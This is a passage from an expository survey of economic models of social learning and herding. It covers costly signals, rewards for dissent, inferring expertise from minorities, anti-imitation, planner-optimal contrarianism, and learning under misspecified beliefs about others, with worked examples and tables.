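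Ivanik and Lukyanov also show that, if *k* < 1 and β > 1/2, people never buy a signal below some minimum precision, and the expected number of purchases is finite even without a fixed fee. Very cheap signals are always available, but only someone who is almost indifferent would find one worth buying, and she would rather buy a stronger one.

Learning can also fail when popularity reacts too quickly. Suppose that *k* = 1, cost equals precision, there is no fixed fee, and the latest choice has a weight of 80 per cent in popularity. The first person buys a signal that is right 52 per cent of the time and picks, say, A. The public belief in A rises only to 0.52, but popularity and the cutoff both jump from 0.5 to 0.9. The second person therefore picks B without investigating. That lowers the cutoff to 0.18, so the third person picks A without investigating.

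People alternate like this forever. The cutoff eventually swings between about 5/6 and 1/6, always too far from 0.52 for any signal to be worth its cost. In the long run, half choose correctly. If popularity were the simple share of earlier choices, the group would learn the truth and almost everyone would choose correctly. As with free signals, the failure comes from the weight that payoffs give to the latest choice, not from what people can see.

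### A fixed fee that never falls

If every signal carries a fixed fee *F*, people buy one only when it is worth more than *F*. The limit on the squared values then implies that the expected number of purchases is at most

μ(1 − μ)/*F*²

where μ is the starting belief. With a starting belief of 0.5 and a fee of 0.05, the bound is 100. It holds for any value of *k* and however popularity changes. Unless some signal can rule out a state completely, a finite number of purchases leaves the public belief short of certainty, so no taste for differing can make learning complete.

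The number of purchases is far below this bound in Ivanik and Lukyanov's illustration, which uses simple shares, a fee of 0.05 and signals that are right two-thirds of the time.

| *k* | Public odds when buying stops | Expected number of signals bought | Chance that the public belief favours the truth | Expected long-run share of correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 1 | 1 | 67% | 67% |
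| 0.3 | 4 to 1 | 3.6 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 8 to 1 | 7 | 89% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 16 to 1 | 10.6 | 94% | 94% |
| 1 | 16 to 1 | 10.6 | 94% | 89% |
| 2 | 16 to 1 | 10.6 | 94% | 69% |
| 5 | 16 to 1 | 10.6 | 94% | 58% |

Belief accuracy and action accuracy both reach 16/17, or 94 per cent, once *k* exceeds 0.735. At odds of 16 to 1, a signal is worth only 0.037 even to an indifferent person, so raising *k* further cannot get people to buy signals again. Above *k* = 15/17, or about 0.88, some people choose the option they think is worse because it is less popular, and action accuracy falls. When signals were free, *k* = 1 led almost everyone to choose correctly, but with this fee it is high enough to reduce action accuracy.

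When *k* = 0.8, the whole group spends an average of about 0.53 on signals, roughly half the value of one correct choice, and long-run accuracy rises from 67 to 94 per cent. A lower fee would allow more learning. With a fee of 0.025 and a large enough *k*, people would keep buying signals until the odds reached 32 to 1.

### Mixed populations and the source of the reward

These results depend on everyone having the same *k*, so that their choices keep pushing popularity towards the point where they are indifferent. A contrarian minority cannot do this. In the earlier example of a confident neutral crowd with one strong contrarian in ten, the contrarians dissent whatever their signals, so they would not acquire one, and neither would the neutral people. Ivanik and Lukyanov do not analyse mixed populations.

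They also take the reward for differing as given, although they suggest analysts as an example. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, by Laster, Bennett and Geoum, offers one possible source of this reward. In their model, employers pay forecasters for accuracy and for the publicity that comes from being right, and everyone who makes the winning forecast shares the publicity. The forecasters all have the same information, but if only publicity matters, they spread their forecasts across the possible outcomes in proportion to each outcome's probability, so the reward produces disagreement without new evidence.

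Laster and colleagues tested the model on forecasts of American economic growth from 1976 to 1995. Independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, tended to stray furthest from the consensus, while those at banks and industrial firms stayed closest to it.

More recent evidence also suggests that forecasters try to stand out. In *Biased surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2026) found that professional forecasters give too much weight to their own information and too little to information that everyone has. In a 2023 working paper with the same title, they found no such bias in the Federal Reserve's internal forecasts, which stay unpublished for five years. They estimated that the incentive to stand out makes the average forecast 30 to 100 per cent more precise, because individual errors cancel out. Onlookers benefit because forecasters reveal more of what they already know, but the estimate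 does not show that forecasters do more research.

Overconfidence, rather than a taste or reward for differing, could also explain the bias. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, reproduce the main patterns in the same survey by assuming that forecasters overrate their own information. Their explanation would need an additional reason why the Federal Reserve's forecasts lack the bias.

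The evidence also varies with the kind of prediction. *Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) found that analysts' earnings forecasts tend to move away from the consensus. But *Do Financial Analysts Herd?*, which uses mergers between brokerage houses as a test, finds that analysts' incentives favour herding. For exchange rates, *Herding in the foreign exchange market* (Allayioti and Garratt) reports mixed results that lean towards forecasters moving away from the consensus.

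Stock recommendations are closest to Ivanik and Lukyanov's example. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, found that analysts move their recommendations towards the consensus. Share prices react more strongly when a revision moves away from the consensus, which suggests that investors know analysts tend to herd and treat dissent as better evidence.

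## When good reasoning leads a person to side with the minority

A person who cares only about being right may also oppose a popular option, because its popularity can be a poor guide to the evidence behind it. Someone who cares about the people who choose after her may have a further reason not to follow the majority.

### A lone diner who may be a local

A newcomer sees two diners in restaurant A and one in restaurant B. She knows that one of the three is a local who knows which restaurant is better, and the other two are tourists who know nothing about either restaurant. She doesn't know who arrived first. Bikhchandani and colleagues use a case like this in their survey to explain a result from *The wisdom of the minority* (Callander and Hörner, 2009).

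Suppose the restaurants start out equally likely to be better, the local is equally likely to arrive first, second or third, and each diner sees how many people are already in each restaurant. A tourist who sees only one diner copies that diner, who may be the local. If the local comes first, both tourists join her and there is no split. If she comes second, she chooses the other restaurant half the time. The last tourist then sees one diner in each restaurant and tosses a coin, so the local is as likely to end up in the majority as alone. If she comes third, half the time she finds both tourists in the worse restaurant and sits alone in the better one.

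When the diners split two to one, the local is therefore three times as likely to be the lone diner as one of the pair. The newcomer should join the lone diner, who is in the better restaurant 75 per cent of the time.

The same reasoning works if nobody knows how many locals there are. In the next table, each earlier diner is a local with a fixed probability, and every tourist makes the best choice she can from the totals.

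| Share of locals | Minority is right, 2–1 split | 3–1 split | 4–1 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 94% | 99% |
| 30% | 62% | 72% | 85% |
| 60% | 43% | 33% | 22% |

When locals are scarce, the lone diner becomes more credible as the crowd across the street grows. Tourists who saw a 2–1 or 3–1 split would have joined the smaller side, so a 4–1 split is very unlikely unless the lone diner arrived last. Only a local would have passed up a restaurant with four diners for an empty one. When locals are common, the majority probably includes several of them, so the usual advice to follow it holds.

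Callander and Hörner's general conditions have the same form. People must differ enough in how well informed they are, there must not be too many well-informed people, and people must see only how many chose each option, as when consumers know only market shares. In this example, a 2–1 split favours the minority only if fewer than half the diners are locals. But Callander and Hörner show that a lone dissenter can be worth following even when most people are well informed.

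A tourist who follows the minority helps herself but leaves the next person worse off. If she joins the lone diner in a 2–1 split, the totals become 2–2, and a tourist who arrives after her learns nothing from them. Her choice also adds no new evidence, although it looks the same as a local's.

### Unequal knowledge when the order is visible

If the newcomer could see the order of arrival, she would ignore the totals and copy the latest diner. That diner saw everything the newcomer sees and may have known something more, so a newcomer with no information of her own cannot do better than copy the latest choice. Smith and Sørensen call the general result the overturning principle. It is not apparent in the two-in-three model because nobody there ever breaks a run of two, so the latest person is never in a minority of one against several.

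Earlier choices of an option can still be evidence against it. In *Essays in Social Learning*, Zhang (2015) studied a population of amateurs, who have no signal, and experts, who have a signal that is usually right. Everyone sees all the earlier choices. If the first person is an amateur, they guess. Later amateurs copy the person just before them.

Suppose that 80 per cent of people are amateurs and that experts' signals are right two times in three. A third person is then more confident in B if the first two people chose A and then B than if both chose B. After B, B, the public odds on B are only 1.23 to 1, because both people were probably amateurs. After A, B, they are 1.75 to 1, because the first choice was probably a guess, while the second reveals an expert's signal, since only an expert would have broken with the first person.

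With *r* as the share of amateurs and *q* as the accuracy of experts, Zhang shows that this reversal occurs exactly when

*r*³ / [(1 − *r*)²(1 + *r*)] > 4*q*(1 − *q*)

The right-hand side is always below 1, so an amateur share of about 62 per cent or more is enough, however accurate the experts are. With a smaller share, the experts must be more accurate.

The reversal changes the third person's belief but not her choice. After either sequence, an amateur picks B and an expert follows her own signal. If signals vary continuously in strength, some people's signals are always close to the cutoff, so a change in belief also changes how often people choose each option. Zhang finds such reversals when most people know almost nothing and the rest know a lot, which may describe patients and doctors, or farmers and agronomists.

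Eyster and Rabin (2011) show in *Rational Observational Learning* that when signals are weak and informed people are very rare, more than 63 per cent of eventual herds include at least one uninformed person who follows the latest choice against every choice before it. A herd can therefore form on one option even after everyone at the start chose the other.

Zhang suspects that reversals are the normal case. If signals are symmetric and can be of any strength, and near-conclusive ones are not too rare, reversals can be ruled out only if no choice ever leaves the public belief between one third and two thirds. The earlier investment example, in which beliefs jump from near certainty to a third or less after one refusal, has this property. Zhang doubts that real groups do, because they are often undecided. The argument is somewhat weaker if near-conclusive signals are rarer, because the excluded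 range then narrows, in one case to between two fifths and three fifths.

### Subtracting a shared source

In those examples, observers learn little about how confident a diner was from the choice between two restaurants. But people can have good reason to reject a popular view even when everyone states exactly how confident they are. *The Limits to Imitation in Rational Observational Learning* (Eyster and Rabin, 2012) illustrates this with an example involving a newspaper, two locals and a tourist.

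Suppose the newspaper reviews a café and puts the odds that it is good at 10 to 1. Two locals read the review, and each has separate private evidence about the café. Without knowing each other's opinions, each concludes that the odds are 2 to 1. The tourist sees the review and both locals' opinions, and she knows that the locals read the review.

All three opinions favour the café, but a local who started from 10 to 1 and ended at 2 to 1 must have had evidence against it with a likelihood ratio of 5. Both locals had such evidence, so the combined odds are

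10 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.4

or 2.5 to 1 against. Suppose the tourist also has a signal of her own in favour of the café, and it is right two times in three. Her odds double to 0.8, a belief of 44 per cent. She should eat elsewhere, although her own signal and everyone she has observed point to the café. Had she treated the three opinions as independent, she would have put the odds at 40 to 1 in favour before even considering her own signal.

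Both locals' opinions already take the review into account. Multiplying those opinions together counts the review twice, so the tourist has to divide by it once. If the locals' opinions stay at 2 to 1, a better review makes her think worse of the café.

| Newspaper's odds on the café | Evidence each local must have had | Tourist's belief before her own signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 in favour | 80% |
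| 2 to 1 | none | 67% |
| 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 against | 50% |
| 10 to 1 | 5 to 1 against | 29% |

Eyster and Rabin call this anti-imitation, meaning that if everyone else's choices are held fixed, a later person becomes less confident in a state as one earlier person shows more confidence in it. A tourist who already knew the locals' opinions would think less of the café after reading the review if the review was better than she had expected from those opinions and her own signal.

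Eyster and Rabin assume that actions reveal beliefs and that people can recover everything relevant from what they see. Somebody then anti-imitates if and only if the group contains a four-person arrangement called a shield. In a shield, two people observe the same third person, directly or through others, but neither observes the other, even indirectly. The fourth person directly observes all three.

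When people choose in single file and everyone sees all earlier choices, there is no shield, because the later of any two people has seen the earlier one's choice. Small changes to this arrangement are enough to create one. If each person sees every earlier choice except the most recent one, as a trader might when reports of trades arrive late, persons 1, 3, 4 and 6 form the first shield. Far down such a line, people imitate about a third of their predecessors, ignore another third and give the remaining third negative weight.

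A person can end up on the opposite side from her own signal and all the beliefs she sees only if there is a shield. When there is one, this happens with positive probability as long as signals vary continuously over their range. Eyster and Rabin call this contrarian behaviour, although people who do it are not contrarians in the sense used here.

The effect is strongest when several people choose at once. Suppose that three people state their beliefs at the same time, three more do so after seeing them, and all six report 90 per cent confidence that an option is good. The first three had independent signals of 9 to 1 in its favour, which together gave the next three odds of 729 to 1. Since the next three still reported only 9 to 1, each must have had evidence of 81 to 1 against the option. An onlooker should conclude that the odds are 729 to 1 that it is bad. If all six had reported 60 per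 cent, she should give it a 23 per cent chance of being good.

People can also abandon the visible consensus when they see only others' choices. Suppose that in each round three new people choose restaurant A, restaurant B or staying at home, and they go out only if they are at least two-thirds sure which restaurant is better. Some have no signal, and the rest have one that is right two times in three. In the first round, one person goes to A and two stay at home. In the second, all three stay at home. Anyone in the second round with a signal for A, or with none, would have gone to A, so all three must have had signals for B. Three signals for B and one for A give odds of 4 to 1 that B is better, so everyone in the third round goes to B, even though the only person to have gone out so far chose A.

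Such episodes can be almost certain to happen eventually. In an example by Eyster and Rabin, people move in groups of five, each group sees only the previous one, and one member of each group is known to have no signal. Suppose that member's belief reflects a surplus of two signals for B, while the other four beliefs each reflect a surplus of one. Those four people must each have just received a signal for A. The next group therefore knows that A is now ahead by two, although everyone it observed favoured B. The probability that this happens at least once approaches one as signals become weaker.

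To make these calculations, the tourist must know who read the review and trust the locals to have weighed it correctly. If the locals had misread it, their lower confidence would not mean that they had evidence against the café. Eyster and Rabin suspect that people rarely anti-imitate so strongly, and they suggest using the prediction to test how people reason. Most experiments on herding use a single file, where good reasoning and many kinds of bad reasoning all lead to imitation.

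### What a planner would ask of each person

The newcomer and the tourist sided with the minority for their own benefit. In *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) ask how people would choose if they also considered the people who choose after them. They imagine a planner who sees every action but no private signals, and who tells each person how to turn her signal into an action. The planner weights each person's payoff by δ times the weight of the previous person's.

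When signals are right two times in three, the only useful thing the planner can do is have people follow their signals for longer. After two choices of A, the planner would ask the third person to follow her signal if δ is above about 0.8. She would then be right 67 per cent of the time instead of 80, but later people would have one more signal to learn from. The table shows the best policies for several weights.

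| Weight on each next person (δ) | Public odds at which a cascade starts | Chance that the cascade is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 4 to 1 | 1 in 5 |
| 0.90 | 8 to 1 | 1 in 9 |
| 0.95 | 16 to 1 | 1 in 17 |
| 0.99 | 64 to 1 | 1 in 65 |

Smith and colleagues prove that, whenever signals are bounded, the range of public beliefs at which a cascade occurs shrinks as δ rises but never vanishes while δ is below 1. At some point, the next person would lose more by using her own signal than others would gain, after discounting, from learning it. Herding can therefore be efficient, even though selfish people herd too soon.

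In an earlier version of the work, *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation*, Smith and Sørensen (2005) attribute herding fundamentally to people being unable to convey what they know through a small number of possible actions, rather than to selfishness. Unselfish people can herd as early as selfish ones, as in Ali and Kartik's model. Here they do so if everyone expects dissent to convey no information, although a better equilibrium exists.

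### Leaning against the popular action

When signals vary in strength, the planner can also ask for something between following a signal and ignoring it. Tian (2016), in a chapter of *Essays in Informational Economics* written with Smith and Sørensen, gives the example of a professor who receives a signal and decides whether to invest. His student sees the decision but not the signal, receives her own signal, and then also decides whether to invest. The signals are those of the earlier unbounded investment example. The professor cares only about the student's payoff.

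A selfish professor invests whenever he thinks the project is more likely good than bad. The unselfish professor uses a higher cutoff when the project already looks good to the public. His cutoff, expressed as odds, is the square root of the public odds. If the public belief is 0.8, or 4 to 1, he invests only if he thinks the odds are at least 2 to 1, a belief of 0.67. If the public belief is 0.9, his cutoff is 0.75.

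The professor leans toward the less expected choice because an expected choice carries little information. At a public belief of 0.8, a selfish professor would decline only on a very discouraging signal, so declining would have a likelihood ratio of 9 and investing only 1.5. With the higher cutoff for investing, the ratios are 5 and 2. The student learns less from each refusal, but refusals are more common and she learns more from each investment.

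The student's accuracy rises from 86.8 to 87.2 per cent, while the professor's own falls from 84.0 to 82.2. If there were only one student and the two payoffs counted equally, the professor's loss would outweigh the student's gain. A smaller lean would still be worthwhile, because a person close to his cutoff loses almost nothing by choosing the other way. The best cutoff would then be about 0.53.

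Smith and colleagues show that, under a condition on signals, the planner wants people to lean this way in every period before a cascade. The more the public belief favours an action, the stronger the evidence a person should require before taking it. They call this behaviour contrarian, and people who follow the planner's instructions are contrarians by rule in the sense used here. At a public belief of 0.8, the student's professor has the same cutoff as a person whose taste for differing is *k* = 1/3 and who faces a unanimous record. But the professor's cutoff depends on the public belief, not on popularity.

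The planner could instead hide the record from early choosers, as Banerjee proposed. That would be less efficient than showing people the record and telling them how much evidence to require for each option, because the right amount depends on what others have already done.

### The condition on signals

The result requires the distribution of signal strengths to be *log-concave*, where a signal's strength is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio. This means that on a plot of how common each strength is, the logarithm of the curve never bends upwards. Such a curve has only one peak, no gaps or spikes, and tails that thin out at least as fast as an exponential curve. Many standard continuous distributions meet the condition, but signals that come in only a few fixed strengths do not.

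Log-concavity guarantees that, for a given cutoff, a higher public belief before an action means a higher public belief after it. This can fail if signals have a gap in the middle. Suppose a signal always moves a person from a starting belief of 0.5 to either between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 1, with beliefs spread evenly over those two ranges. If the public belief is 0.80, only people with favourable signals invest, and one investment raises the odds from 4:1 to 36:1. If the public belief is 0.85, some people with unfavourable signals also invest, so one investment raises the odds only from about 5.7:1 to 17:1, leaving the group less confident than if it had started at 0.80.

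Without log-concavity, a higher public belief need not call for a stronger lean. When the condition holds, selfish people can never enter a cascade after the first period, although they can still herd. It also rules out the reversals that Zhang found when everyone sees the full order, because those occur only where a higher belief before an action can lead to a lower one after it. Which result applies to a real group therefore depends on how knowledge is distributed among its members. Log-concavity is likely to fail in a population of near-amateurs with a few experts.

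### A reward for being copied

Smith and colleagues show that a planner can use payments to get selfish people to lean against the crowd, which they would not do just because she asked. Each payment depends on the public belief, the person's own action and the next person's action. When people choose between two actions and no cascade is under way, each person receives more if the next person copies them than if the next person does the opposite. Tian compares the scheme to the way academics gain from citations.

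Payments for being copied can encourage dissent. The formula gives the following payments in the professor's case when both payoffs count equally, the public belief is 0.8, and a correct choice is worth 1.

| Professor's choice | Student copies him | Student does the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Invests, the popular choice | +0.03 | −0.50 |
| Declines, the unpopular choice | +0.76 | −1.33 |

The student has her own signal, so her choice is evidence about whether the professor was right. If he declines on good grounds, she will often decline too and he gains a lot, but if he declines just to be different, she will probably invest and he loses more. At even odds, declining earns him about 0.10 more on average than investing, so he leans towards declining. Unlike a reward for differing from earlier choices, this scheme gives a large reward for dissent only if the dissent persuades someone who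 has her own evidence.

The planner needs to know how strong people's signals are and how the next person will interpret each action. An employer who gave a bonus to anyone whose choice was copied would match the direction of the planner's payments but not their sizes. If the bonus were the same for both actions, people would do best to take whichever one the next person was already likely to take, and the crowd's choices would become less informative.

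### Telling the three apart

| Reason for opposing the majority | Who gains | What people know about the order of moves | What the dissent tells others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minority may be the expert | The person who follows it | Only the totals | A great deal if it is an expert's, nothing if it is an amateur's |
| The majority shares a source | The person who subtracts it, and those who learn from her | Who could observe whom | Everything she has learned, if her action reveals her belief |
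| Later people need evidence | Later people, at some cost to her | The full sequence | Less than a selfish person's dissent, but agreement tells them more |

An experimenter could separate these motives by changing one fact at a time. If the newcomer were shown which person arrived last, she would copy that person, even if he were in the majority. Telling the tourist that the locals had never seen the review would make all three opinions independent support for the café. Telling the professor that nobody would see his choice would remove his reason to lean toward the minority. A person who simply disliked popular options would still avoid them in all three cases.

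## When people misjudge how much others follow or oppose

The tourist at the café could discount the locals' opinions correctly only because she knew that they had read the same review. Most of the models so far similarly assume that everyone knows how common each type is, even if nobody can tell who is who, but real onlookers have to guess. A parent who sees that most families at her child's school have refused a vaccine doesn't know how many of them looked into it and how many copied the others. If she guesses wrong, she gives their choices the wrong weight, and seeing later choices may not correct her mistake, because she misreads those too.

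### Guessing wrong about how many people copy

Bohren (2016), in *Informational Herding with Model Misspecification*, studies a sequence of people who each want their choice to match the true state, which is one of two. A fixed share of them, the independents (Bohren calls them uninformed), see only their own signal. The others also see every earlier choice and apply Bayes' rule, but they all hold the same wrong belief about the share of independents. This belief persists because nobody ever learns what earlier people had seen.

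With the signals from the earlier unbounded investment example, an independent is right three times in four. Suppose that 30 per cent of people are independents and that the rest have become almost certain of one option, so they all choose it. Only independents now dissent, and their dissents make up 7.5 per cent of all choices if the crowd is right and 22.5 per cent if it is wrong. Onlookers' conclusions depend on the rates they expected.

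| Believed share of independents | Dissents expected if the crowd is right | Dissents expected if the crowd is wrong | Effect of the actual dissents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5% | 7.5% | Even a right crowd looks wrong |
| 30% | 7.5% | 22.5% | Onlookers can tell a right crowd from a wrong one |
| 60% | 15% | 45% | Even a wrong crowd looks right |

Onlookers in the last row underestimate how much others copy. When the crowd is wrong, people dissent 22.5 per cent of the time. That is closer to the 15 per cent these onlookers expect from a right crowd than to the rate they expect from a wrong one, so they grow more confident in the wrong option. Onlookers in the first row overestimate copying. When the crowd is right, people dissent exactly as often as these onlookers expect from a wrong crowd. The onlookers lose confidence until the crowd breaks up, then become confident in one option or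 the other, and lose confidence again.

The exact boundaries come from weighing dissents against agreements. Let *r* be the true share of independents and *g* the onlookers' guess. A dissent always counts 3 to 1 against the crowd, because only independents dissent. An agreement counts (4 − *g*)/(4 − 3*g*) to 1 in the crowd's favour, which rises with *g*. Confidence in a wrong option grows on average if

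(1 − 3*r*/4) ln[(4 − *g*)/(4 − 3*g*)] > (3*r*/4) ln 3

and confidence in a right option shrinks on average if

(1 − *r*/4) ln[(4 − *g*)/(4 − 3*g*)] < (*r*/4) ln 3

| True share of independents | Beliefs cycle forever if the guess is below | A wrong belief can lock in if the guess is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.55% | 1.65% |
| 10% | 5.5% | 16% |
| 30% | 16% | 48% |
| 50% | 27% | 78% |
| 70% | 38% | never |

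Learning is complete when the guessed share of independents lies between the two limits. Bohren proves that the true share always lies strictly between them, so a slightly wrong guess does no lasting harm. In this example, if more than two thirds of people are independents, even onlookers who think that nobody copies cannot lock in a wrong belief. Below that share, onlookers whose guess is high enough can lock in either a right or a wrong belief, but the theorem does not give the probability of each.

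Someone who reasons correctly cannot become certain of a falsehood, but someone who misjudges how many others are copying can. This mistake can also make a wrong crowd harder to correct as it grows, whereas a cascade in the standard model does not get harder to correct. If 30 per cent of people choose independently but everyone believes 60 per cent do, fifty more choices typically multiply the odds on the wrong option by about 90. A health agency correcting a false belief about a vaccine should therefore publish early, because a later correction has to be stronger. If people overestimate copying instead, the agency has to keep publishing, because whenever it stops, the crowd will drift away from the right choice.

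Growing resistance to new information is therefore weaker evidence of a taste for conformity than it first appeared. People who only want to be right also become harder to persuade as the crowd grows, if they mistake copied choices for independent opinions.

### Taking every choice for a fresh opinion

In the extreme case, everyone copies others but believes that nobody else does. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, assume that people read each earlier choice as if it reflected only that person's own signal. They intend this to describe inattention, where people fail to think through what their predecessors had seen. If a hundred diners in a row choose restaurant A and signals are right two times in three, a person who reasons correctly puts the odds that A is better at 4 to 1, while a naive person puts them at more than a million trillion trillion to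 one.

Naive people can go wrong even when everyone states exactly how confident they are. Suppose the first two people have signals for B and everyone after them has a signal for A. Each naive person multiplies all the odds stated before her, then combines the result with her own signal.

| Person | Own signal | Odds on B that she states | Odds on B from all the signals so far |
|---|---|---|---|
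| 1 | B | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | B | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 3 | A | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 4 | A | 16 to 1 | even |
| 5 | A | 256 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 6 | A | 65,536 to 1 | 1 to 4 |

The second person's statement already contains the first person's signal, so the third person counts that signal twice. The fourth counts it four times and the fifth eight times. However long the sequence, the first signal carries half of the total weight and the second a quarter. Adding more people therefore cannot correct misleading early signals. If people reasoned correctly, each would ignore everyone but her immediate predecessor, whose stated odds include all the earlier evidence, and the group would learn the truth.

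In simulations of their main example, in which signals vary continuously in strength, Eyster and Rabin find that naive people become fully confident of the wrong state 11 per cent of the time. People who reason correctly could not be that confident and wrong that often. Naive people can even end up worse off by watching others. In one variant, three people take turns forever and get a fresh signal each time. Any of them would learn the truth alone, but together they may all become certain of the wrong state.

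Sánchez Peña (2026), in *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, repaired a gap in the proof that naive people always end up certain of one state or the other. The original argument showed only that the weighted total of the signals is not exactly zero after any finite number of people, so the total could still shrink towards zero. The correction rules this out, so the original result still holds.

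### Several mistaken groups at once

People in a real crowd are unlikely to all make the same mistake. Bohren and Hauser (2021), in *Learning with Heterogeneous Misspecified Models*, give a test for which beliefs can last when groups with different mistakes learn from the same record. The test supposes that each group has become certain of some state, not necessarily the same one, and compares how often people would then take each action with how often each group expects them to in each state. Apart from exact ties, these beliefs can last if and only if, for every group, the state it believes in explains the frequencies better than the other state does, given what that group expects. The measure of fit is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence per observation used earlier to compare populations.

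From any starting belief, the crowd has a positive probability of reaching a pattern that passes the test and in which all groups agree. A pattern of disagreement must meet a further condition, because groups that start with the same belief may never move far enough apart. Bohren and Hauser show that it is enough for one group to read the most informative actions as stronger evidence for its eventual belief than the other group does.

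The test requires two states and a population that agrees on how signals and actions rank as evidence, which excludes a mix of Houston and Dallas drivers. It also requires that some people are independents and that the others recognise that independents exist.

One of their applications has three groups that differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. Level-1 people are independents. Level-2 people are naive and think everyone else is level 1. Level-3 people know level-2 people copy, but think everyone else is level 2 apart from a tiny share of independents.

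Suppose that A is better and that independents' signals lead them to the right choice three times in four. Level-2 people expect 75 per cent of choices to be for A if A is better and 25 per cent if B is, so they side with the majority. If they become certain of A, level-3 people expect almost everyone to choose A whichever option is better, with dissent coming only from a few independents. Level-3 people then see far more dissent than they can explain. In their model, each dissent is three times as likely if B is better, so they become certain of B. Similarly, if level-2 people become certain of B, level-3 people become certain of A.

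So the two groups can never settle on the same answer. Whether they settle at all depends on whether level-2 people remain in the majority camp.

| Level 1 / level 2 / level 3 | Share choosing A when level 2 is sure of A | Share choosing B when level 2 is sure of B | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 50% / 20% | 72.5% | 57.5% | Lasting disagreement, with either group right |
| 60% / 20% / 20% | 65% | 35% | Lasting disagreement, with level 2 right |
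| 20% / 20% / 60% | 35% | 25% | Beliefs keep cycling |

In the second row, the people who reason further are the ones who end up wrong. Like the tourist, they discount choices they think were copied, but most of those choices were independent. An outsider might mistake them for contrarians, though they don't dislike popular options.

It can help if people make the same mistake to different degrees. In the earlier example, where 30 per cent of the population are independents, a wrong belief can lock in if everyone guesses that the share is 60 per cent. If half of the onlookers guess 40 per cent and half guess 80 per cent, the average guess is the same, but everyone learns the truth. The less naive half stop following a wrong crowd, and the others then learn from their choices. Bohren and Hauser prove that, when signals are symmetric and both groups overestimate the share of independents, a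 planner who looks only at the average guess will sometimes intervene needlessly but will never miss a crowd at risk of locking in a wrong belief.

They also generalise Bohren's result, showing that learning is complete if everyone who learns from others has a nearly correct picture of the population and its signals.

### When a tiny mistake about tastes ruins learning

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, the state, such as a product's quality, can take any value in a range. The population is large, and people have different tastes. Each person gets one private signal at the start, then in every later round meets someone at random and sees that person's current choice. If people know how tastes are distributed, they all learn the true state. But for any distribution and any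 state, there is an arbitrarily small error about the distribution that makes everyone certain of that state, regardless of which state is true.

Fake reviews show how this happens. Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1, and that the share of genuine customers who recommend a product equals the quality they believe it has. 5 per cent of people are paid to recommend it regardless, but everyone thinks the figure is 4 per cent. True quality is 0.5, and customers initially believe this. They expect 52 per cent of people to recommend the product but see 52.5 per cent, so they raise their estimate of quality to 0.505 to explain the difference. Genuine customers then recommend it slightly more often, so recommendations again exceed expectations and the estimate rises again.

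This follows a simplified version of the model that Frick and colleagues use to explain the result. People see the whole population's choices in each round and fit their belief to the latest ones. The estimate passes 0.82 after 100 rounds and 0.95 after 220, and approaches 1. A worthless product would end up with the same perfect reputation. By then, people see as many recommendations as they expect, so they have no way to notice their error.

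The estimate can drift so far because the initial signals depended directly on the product's true quality, but later choices depend on it only through other people's beliefs. Frick and colleagues say that learning has become decoupled from the state, which here means the product's true quality.

The drift can be extremely slow. In the full model, people meet one person per round and give old observations as much weight as new ones. Under Frick and colleagues' approximation for late rounds, the estimate in this example would rise only to about 0.57 after a million rounds. They acknowledge that a small enough error has little effect at any fixed date. Their theorem gives more reason to worry about moderate errors in long-lived populations than about tiny errors.

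People who underestimate how much tastes vary become certain of a middling state, while those who overestimate it usually become certain of one extreme or the other. A coarse scale can prevent these mistakes. If quality could only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, customers who saw half a percentage point more recommendations than they expected would still believe it was 0.5, because the difference would be too small to justify moving up a step. With any finite set of states, people learn the truth if their error is small enough, but the error must be smaller when there are more states. A central bank or consumer agency might therefore do better to publish a rough grade than a precise figure.

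A minority who know the true distribution of tastes can also keep the others approximately right, provided they know exactly how many people are mistaken. If the minority are even slightly wrong about that number, the whole population can again become certain of an arbitrary state.

### Why both results hold

Bohren and Hauser assume that some people always act on their own signals. These people's choices still depend on the state however confident everyone else becomes, and a small misjudgement cannot outweigh the evidence they provide. Frick and colleagues' model has no such people. If we add some to the fake-review example, the two results become the extremes of a range. Suppose a known share of genuine customers ignore others and judge by their own experience, and the fraction of these customers who recommend the product equals its true quality.

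| Share of genuine customers who judge for themselves | Long-run belief about a product of quality 0.50 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.00 |
| 0.1% | 0.96 |
| 1% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.55 |

With any fixed share of independents, the damage vanishes as the error shrinks. But whether a crowd can tolerate an error of one percentage point depends on how many of its members still check for themselves. The same is true in Bohren's model. When 1 per cent of people are independents, guessing that 2 per cent are is enough to lock in a wrong belief.

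When people choose one at a time and everyone sees all earlier choices, having only finitely many possible states does not make up for a lack of independents. Frick and colleagues report that small errors can still ruin learning in this setting. Once people are nearly certain, each choice carries so little information that a slight misreading can outweigh it.

### Thinking too little of other people's evidence

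People can also misjudge how good others' evidence is. In *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2024) study a queue of people with unbounded signals who all see the whole record and want only to be right, with no independents among them. People read their own signals correctly but share a mistaken view of everyone else's. They are condescending if they underestimate how often others get very strong signals, and anti-condescending if they overestimate it.

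The measure is an exponent, α. The chance that a signal leaves someone with a belief of *x* or less in one of the states, starting from even odds, is roughly proportional to *x*^α when *x* is small. A larger α means that very strong signals are rarer. Let α′ be the exponent that people attribute to others. When people misjudge the exponent, Arieli and colleagues prove that learning is efficient, in the earlier sense of a finite expected number of wrong choices, if and only if

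0 < α′ − α < 1

Outside this range, the group does not even settle on the right choice with certainty.

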